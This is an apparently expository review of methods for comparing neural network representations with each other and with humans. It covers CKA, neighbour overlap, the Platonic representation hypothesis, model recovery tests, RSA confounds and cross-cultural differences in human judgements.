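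Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the pairs at once. The analyst shifts each system's vectors so that they average zero, then multiplies them together to get a similarity matrix for each system. If K_A and K_B are these matrices,

CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries in K_A and K_B) / (size of K_A × size of K_B)

where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two matrices are the same apart from an overall scale. For items on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is only 0.25 for A and B.

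The difference matters for generalisation. If both systems generalised by distance, as Shepard proposed for people, both would extend a new fact about dogs to wolves first. System A would then extend it to vehicles well before fruit, while System B would treat vehicles and fruit about equally.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by how much each image's nearest neighbours overlapped from one model to another. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike. The researchers also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, using the ten nearest neighbours of each. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance but means that most of the neighbours still differed. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement. In a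 separate test, they derived similarities between colours from how often the colours occurred together in pictures, and separately from language models. Both sets of similarities roughly matched how people perceive colours.

### How network size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Wider layers produce longer vectors, and when few items are compared, CKA between long vectors is well above zero even if they are unrelated. Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and items. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that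 is the highest of 768 scores.

To correct for both effects, the researchers compare each score with what the same networks would get from mismatched data:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one.
2. Compare all the layers again and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the score *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed.
4. Convert the real score *s* to (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), counting anything below zero as zero.

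Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since identical arrangements always have the same neighbours, but different arrangements can have the same neighbours too.

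### How fine the shared structure is

Neighbour overlap on 1,024 pictures may show only that two models recognise the same broad categories. With so few pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) still compared ten neighbours, but drew them from up to 15 million pictures and captions. Overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, and the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed strongly in the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten.

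Some of this fall comes from the measure. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of millions than in a set of a thousand, so the larger set is a stricter test. Shi and colleagues estimated the effect by enlarging a set of pictures from 256 to 16,384. Each doubling cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third and between vision models by about 14%, but hardly changed the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different starting points. The steeper fall between vision and language models suggests that they do arrange similar items differently. More generally, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a score depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models.

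Brief captions explain only part of why language models agree less with vision models than vision models do with each other. Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement with vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, where it was just over half the level between two good vision models, as measured by RSA. They attribute the remaining difference to fine detail, since agreement was highest when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model. In another of their comparisons, however, agreement differed less between broad and fine structure. It was at most 84% of the level between vision models for how whole categories relate, and 77% to 85% for pictures within a category.

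They also repeated the original test with newer language models. Agreement with vision models levelled off when they measured the language models' ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the upward trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text.

### Is the global trend real?

Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap considers only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA considers all the items and depends on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. In the example, both systems link dog to wolf, car to van and apple to pear. System A also links wolf to car and van to apple,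 while System B links van to dog and wolf to apple, so the two trees share three of their five links.

Across the same number of vision–language pairs, tree overlap, like neighbour overlap, remained after calibration and generally rose with model size. The researchers then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the models. Under a rule that cut the credit to 37% for a 1% difference, less than 6% of the agreement remained on either measure. The rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative because stricter rules necessarily lower the scores. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, near and far, but much less on distances.

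The tree is weaker evidence about the overall arrangement than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and all three shared links in the example join an item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by real vision and language models, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

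They mainly object to the calibration. The threshold *c* is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match. If one layer's chance score rises quickly as models grow, calibration can remove a genuine trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.08, so the larger model appears less similar. The table shows how strongly CKA with vision models rose with size in four families of language models, before and after calibration.

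| Family | Trend before | Trend after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues calibrated scores from a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction in all four families. This does not establish global convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Huh's method limits extreme activation values before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap, which makes the local trend less secure too.

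The 2026 studies therefore leave the global trend unresolved. They all find that separately trained vision and language models share some structure, particularly about which broad kinds of thing belong together. Whether more capable models share more structure depends on the measure, the models and how the data is prepared.

### Dimensions that many vision networks share

An overall similarity score could reflect moderate agreement on all dimensions or close agreement on a few. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks. They fitted a linear formula to predict each dimension's values from another network's activations, then tested the predictions on pictures not used in the fitting. A dimension's universality is the median correlation between predicted and actual values across the other networks. They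 calculated its brain similarity in the same way, using scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs.

The table shows how closely universality and brain similarity were related. The last column controls for the share of a layer's variation that each dimension explains, because dimensions that explain more are likely to be more universal.

| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation | With control |
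|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies, different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 designs, same task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 tasks, same design | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained copies | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain, but a few appeared in nearly every trained network and matched the brain well. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Comparisons with brain scans may therefore reveal little about the many other ways networks differ.

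Natural pictures have enough regularity that even untrained networks respond to them in some of the same ways. Among these networks, the more universal dimensions again matched the brain better. But their shared dimensions matched it much less well than those of trained networks, so learning must have contributed to the match.

Chen and Bonner's study cannot show whether networks and people combine the parts of an object in the same way, because it removed all information about where in a picture a feature occurred. A network needs that information to tell a wolf from an elephant made of the same pieces. Their result is compatible with the evidence that networks predict brain activity largely through texture.

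### From agreement among models to agreement with people

In the survey of 162 vision models, those that shared more structure with other models also tended to match people better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions about the brain from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the ideal representation, then models should resemble the brain more closely when they are larger, trained on more varied tasks or trained on several kinds of data. The same reasoning applies to people's judgements, but the evidence there is mixed. More varied training pictures generally helped vision networks match people, but size did not.

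Models can also agree because they learned from similar data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) accepts that separately trained models share a common structure, but rejects the conclusion that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead come from the algorithms, the way human brains process information, or the environments on Earth where people produce all the data. The paper describes a simulation in which a learner had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing each with words and pictures it already knew. With about 21 known pairs, it matched them correctly around 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Text and pictures evidently have enough structure in common to support some word learning, but that structure might still come from people, who wrote the text and chose what to photograph.

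This objection matters mainly for cases that the human data don't cover. If all capable learners had to find the same concepts, a model's concepts should match ours in those cases too, but there is little reason to expect a match if the model copied regularities from human data.

Models can agree with one another because they share a fault. Most standard vision networks failed on the same sketches, while people failed on different sketches from the networks. Similarly, if several networks had all learned to apply "wolf" to snow, they might place snowy scenes close together and so score highly on neighbour overlap. Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If both wolves and snow activate a representation, its activity alone does not show whether it stands for wolves, snow or either one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how representations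 vary together cannot resolve this, so researchers who use them may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared concept.

Developers' choices could also make models alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many designers aim for human-like reasoning and that available hardware favours certain designs, so models might converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect systems built for one narrow purpose to converge less, because these may do better with a shortcut than with a general model of the world.

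Researchers could separate these explanations by training networks on data that people had little part in selecting, such as recordings from automatic sensors, and comparing the networks' concepts with people's. They could also test existing models on items where a shared shortcut and the human concept would lead to different answers, such as a wolf on a beach or a snowy field with no animal in it. If the models gave the same answers as one another but different answers from people, that would be evidence that they share the shortcut.

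## Testing the measures themselves

Most of the comparisons so far end in a score. Researchers cannot check directly whether the model with the highest score is the most like people, because they do not know how people's own representations are arranged. They can, however, test the scoring methods on artificial data, where they know the right answer in advance.

### Model recovery

In a model recovery test, a researcher has a known model answer the questions that people would normally answer, then analyses its answers as if they had come from people. The analysis should usually give the highest score to the model that produced the answers. If other models often score higher, a high score on real human data is much weaker evidence that a model resembles people.

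Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, applied this test to linear probing, the method of adjusting a network's vectors to human data before scoring it:

1. Fit a separate adjustment for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS.
2. Set each model's temperature so that its answers vary as much as people's do.
3. Pick one model and draw an answer from its probabilities for each triplet in a new set.
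4. Fit all 20 models to these answers from scratch, including the one that produced them, and score them on pictures left out of the fitting.
5. Count a success only if the model that produced the answers scores highest.

The second step matters because noiseless answers would make the test too easy. Avitan and Golan adjusted every model to the human noise ceiling, which they estimated at 67.8%. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes, using each of the 20 models as the source 30 times. Random guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time.

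| Artificial answers used for fitting | Candidate models | Right model found |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | 20 | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | 20 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | Under 80% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | About 70% |

The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 often ranked first when another model had produced the answers. Four of the 20 models ranked below second place, on average, on answers they had produced themselves.

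In many of these errors, the analysis confused models that differed in training or architecture, which are differences that researchers use such scores to study. It identified the right type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) only 73.7% of the time, and it distinguished convolutional networks from transformers 70.3% of the time.

This weakens some of the results from 2022. After probing, one of the two best networks in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues had been trained to match captions and the other on labels. Avitan and Golan found a similar tie among their models, where several came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly ahead. Such ties cannot show which kind of training is more human-like. The 2022 finding that the training objective mattered more than the architecture is better supported, because it also appeared in the unadjusted vectors.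 The claim that architecture makes no difference after probing is less certain, because probing can itself remove differences between models.

### Why a better fit can hide the right model

For example, suppose model A's vectors give colour three times as much weight as kind of object, model B's do the reverse, and people give kind twice as much weight as colour. Without adjustment, B matches people better. Probing adjusts both models to people's weights, so they predict the same choices. If we then use the adjusted version of A to generate artificial answers, B can fit them as well as A can, and which model scores higher is a matter of chance.

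Real networks differ in more than a few weights, so probing usually leaves some trace of the original. Avitan and Golan found that the further probing had moved a model's similarity structure, the harder it was to identify that model as the source of its own answers. Models were also harder to identify if their adjusted vectors varied along many dimensions. The number of adjustable entries in the matrix does not seem to be the cause, because reducing every model to 500 dimensions did not make the models easier to identify. This evidence comes from a regression across only 20 models, so it suggests causes but does not prove them.

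Researchers can limit how flexible the adjustment is. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility: no adjustment, a separate weight for each number in the vector, a matrix that reduces the vector to ten numbers, and a full matrix. More flexible adjustments predicted people's choices better but made it harder to recover the right model. Someone building a tool to predict how shoppers will group products can therefore reasonably choose the full matrix, while a researcher who wants to know which network works most like a person has reason to use a less flexible adjustment, even though it predicts choices less well.

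Better test pictures might ease this trade-off. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing pictures that make the models disagree, as the studies of controversial stimuli did. They also suggest barring negative weights, so that features can't cancel one another out, and developing models that need less adjustment.

The recovery rates depend on which models are compared, and they may not apply to brain recordings, which the study did not simulate. In one respect the test was easier than real research, because the model that produced the artificial answers was always among the candidates. No existing network is an exact copy of human vision, so an analysis could pass this test and still give misleading results on human data. Each set of artificial answers also came from a single model, whereas the real answers came from thousands of people, who may differ from one another.

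### When similarity matrices agree for the wrong reason

The usual form of representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem because it involves no fitting. But two systems that use different features can still have similar matrices if those features happen to be correlated in the test pictures.

Suppose system A records only how round an object is, and system B only how colourful it is:

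| Object | Roundness (A) | Colourfulness (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 9 | 10 |
| Apple | 8 | 8 |
| Hammer | 2 | 1 |
| Saw | 1 | 2 |
| Steel ball | 10 | 1 |
| Red ruler | 0 | 9 |

The first four objects form six pairs. The distances within these pairs in A correlate at 0.95 with those in B, so the two systems look almost identical, although they record no property in common. The correlation is high because the fruits in this set are both round and colourful, and the tools are neither. Replacing the apple and the hammer with the steel ball and the red ruler changes the correlation to −0.49.

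In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced the same effect in real networks. They trained one network to classify ordinary small photographs in ten categories. They trained others on copies in which the position of a single changed pixel revealed the category. These networks learned to use only the pixel, so they classified marked photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on unmarked ones.

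For one of the pixel networks, the researchers chose pixel positions that mirrored the ordinary network's similarity structure. If the ordinary network placed cats near dogs, for example, they put the cat pixel near the dog pixel. On marked pictures, this pixel network's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions did not mirror that structure.

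The same trick worked with recordings from monkeys' brains. Networks that relied only on a small patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmarked pictures the monkeys had seen. But here too the researchers had used the recordings to decide where to put the patches, and ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain a cue that informative.

Their last experiment answers much of this objection. They arranged the pixels by an ordinary hierarchy of categories, without using any brain data. Pixels for living things went in one part of the picture and those for non-living things in another, with faces near other faces and bodies near other bodies. The resulting network matched scans of the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. Any feature that varies along with such a hierarchy might therefore produce a good score,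 and many probably do. For example, dogs and cats resemble each other in colour, texture and shape, and differ from ships in all three.

The results of Dujmović and colleagues show that a match between networks and brains cannot by itself rule out such features as the explanation. They acknowledge that the results do not show that these features explain any published match. Because the pixel networks' scores collapsed on unmarked pictures, researchers can address this by changing the pictures in a way that separates the possible features. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) calls for more studies of this kind.

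Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure used in much of the work on convergence between models, has the same weakness. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a test with pictures made, much like metamers, to produce the same representations in one network as ordinary photographs. Features that normally occur together no longer did so in these pictures, and the network's similarity to a second network fell drastically.

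This problem remains even with good statistics. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents RSA methods that generalise correctly to new people and test items, according to simulations with networks and brain data. But if round things are usually colourful in the whole stock of pictures, a match between A and B will also generalise to new pictures from that stock. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) also argues that RSA leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain, but attributes this to the different similarity measures that researchers can use within RSA.

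Another approach is to compare only the information relevant to a particular task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes such a measure and shows in a simulation that correlations irrelevant to the task can dominate RSA but not the new measure. On monkey recordings, however, the two measures tended to agree. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet matched the monkeys less well on both.

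### Strong features and important features

Similarity measures give the most weight to whatever varies most in a system's activations. This would be reasonable if the features that vary most were also the most important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training networks on tasks with known solutions.

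In the simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and was trained to report two features. The easy feature was the value of a particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for combinations of inputs that were not in its training data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variation and the hard one for only about 5%.

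If the easy feature accounts for ten times as much variation as the hard one, two inputs that differ only in the easy feature lie about three times as far apart as two that differ only in the hard one. RSA therefore mostly reflects the easy feature. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks.

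Part of the reason is that the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers taught it the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The other part is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check for "X or Y, but not both", or for "X without Y, or Y without X". Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps and resulting vectors differ.

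The network used the weak signal. By shifting the activations along the direction for the hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the easy one.

Strength did matter when another learner used the representations. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's vectors to predict a label that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were reliable, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. So a similarity matrix may be a poor guide to what a network can compute but a better guide to how a simple learner will generalise from its vectors. This helps explain why networks that matched people's odd-one-out choices also tended to match them in the dinosaur game, where a simple learner worked from each network's vectors.

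Networks do not always represent simple features most strongly. When trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though both learned colour first. With three objects in the picture, both represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. These networks were small, and their tasks were artificial, designed so that every feature was equally important to the output. Another group found that in networks trained on ImageNet, simpler features also tended to have more influence on the network's decisions, so the most strongly represented features in those networks may often be the important ones.

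The same bias could affect sparse autoencoders. They learn to rebuild a network's activations as accurately as possible, so they may leave out a weak feature that the network needs.

It could also distort the noise ceiling, at least in brain studies, where researchers often set the ceiling by how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two people might compute the same complicated thing with different brain activity. That part of their activity would then count as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling by matching only the simple features that people represent in the same way. Nobody knows how strongly brains favour simple features, so this remains a possibility.

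### Prediction scores or controlled experiments

These technical problems are part of a wider dispute about what a good score can show. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) challenge the common claim that neural networks are the best available models of how people recognise objects. They note that the claim rests on networks' success in classifying photographs, predicting people's errors and predicting brain activity, but argue that none of these shows that a network and a person work in the same way.

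A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, but it has no gears or springs, so studying it would reveal nothing about them. To find out whether two systems share a mechanism, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and check whether both respond alike. An image of a cat with elephant skin allows this kind of test because it separates shape from texture. An answer of "cat" suggests the system relied on shape, and "elephant" suggests texture. An overall prediction score doesn't show which feature produced it, or what to change if it is low.

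Much of their criticism concerns Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Brain-Score includes data from the seventeen sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used, but averages across the conditions. This discards the comparison between photographs and sketches, for example, which was the purpose of the original experiment.

The rankings also rested on little data at the time. Brain-Score's comparison with the brain area most associated with object recognition used five studies of three monkeys in total, with two very similar sets of pictures. Two tests based on an earlier visual area correlated at only 0.42, and one network ranked in the top ten on one of them and below 110th on the other.

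Bowers and colleagues also claim that networks explain almost none of the findings about human vision. They recommend judging networks by whether they reproduce the results of many different experiments, because there are far fewer ways to explain a wide range of findings than to explain one. They also want researchers to consider psychological theories that explain such findings but can't get a Brain-Score because they can't process photographs.

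The journal published 29 commentaries with the article. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) rejected both the exaggerated claims for networks and the pessimism of Bowers and colleagues. They argued that a good model should explain, predict and be able to process real images, and that researchers shouldn't sacrifice one of these aims for another. They added that networks change quickly, so today's failures may not last. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) agreed that networks often use strategies unlike people's, argued that the problem was getting worse, and called for better training data and learning algorithms. Slagter (2023) was also sympathetic, but wanted a different approach, because people actively guide their own perception while networks passively receive pictures. Others objected that the critics had no better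 model, and proposed adding more kinds of comparison to the public rankings.

Later results support both sides. Some networks now come close to people's shape bias or exceed it, consistent with Wichmann and colleagues' point about rapid change. But the visual anagram tests showed that training on restyled pictures raises shape bias but does little to improve a network's ability to combine the parts of an object. A single controlled experiment can therefore also mislead if a network can pass it for more than one reason. This strengthens the case for using many different experiments, but it is less clearly an argument against public rankings, which could score the difference between conditions instead of the average across them.

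*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the underlying principle that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. Model recovery and the pixel networks are ways to check whether a method meets this standard. When a network that relies on one pixel gets the same RSA score as an ordinary network, that score is a very weak test of whether a network uses shape.

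### Which people, and how much they differ

Even a perfect measure would depend on whose judgements it used. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the participants for THINGS were recruited online. The sample is large, but that doesn't make it representative of people in general.

Some biases that researchers look for in networks vary between groups of people. In 1997, Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner compared children learning English with children learning Japanese. When the experimenters gave a new name to an object with a complex shape, both groups extended the name to things of the same shape. When the object had a simple shape, the English learners still mostly went by shape, while the Japanese learners were divided between shape and material. A network that was equally divided would look like a poor match for the English learners and a good match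 for the Japanese learners.

Few studies have compared a model with several populations. In the work on sensory judgements described earlier, Raja Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name colours in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. The colour names GPT-4 gave differed between the languages much as people's do. A model can therefore reproduce more than one group's categories, depending on the language of the question.

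In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave GPT models questions from an international survey of values. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people. The researchers also ran a test closer to concepts, asking which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and a beard. Hair and a beard are the same kind of thing, while hair and shampoo are used together. GPT tended to group by kind, as people in Western countries do more often than people elsewhere. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and answers about values needn't follow the same pattern as judgements about objects. Still, the results show that a model can give human-like answers that match only some groups of people.

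People within one country differ too, and averaging can hide this. Suppose half of a group judges objects only by shape and the other half only by colour. Asked to pick the odd one out from a red ball, a blue ball and a red box, the first half picks the box and the second half picks the blue ball. In the average, the red ball is equally similar to the other two. A model that gave shape and colour equal weight would match the average perfectly but would not describe how anyone in the group judges.

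The noise ceiling for this triplet would be 50%, although nobody in the group ever hesitates or makes a mistake. A ceiling based on agreement between people can't distinguish lasting differences between them from random changes of mind. Researchers could separate the two by giving each person the same triplets twice. If people repeat their own answers much more often than they match other people's, a model of the average is missing lasting differences between them.

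THINGS is poorly suited to studying individuals in this way. It averages about 380 answers per person, and most triplets went to only one person. That may be enough to estimate whether someone relies more on colour or on kind, but not to map how they arrange 1,854 objects. A study of individual differences would need fewer objects and many more answers from each person. To show which differences are cultural, it would also need participants from several countries.
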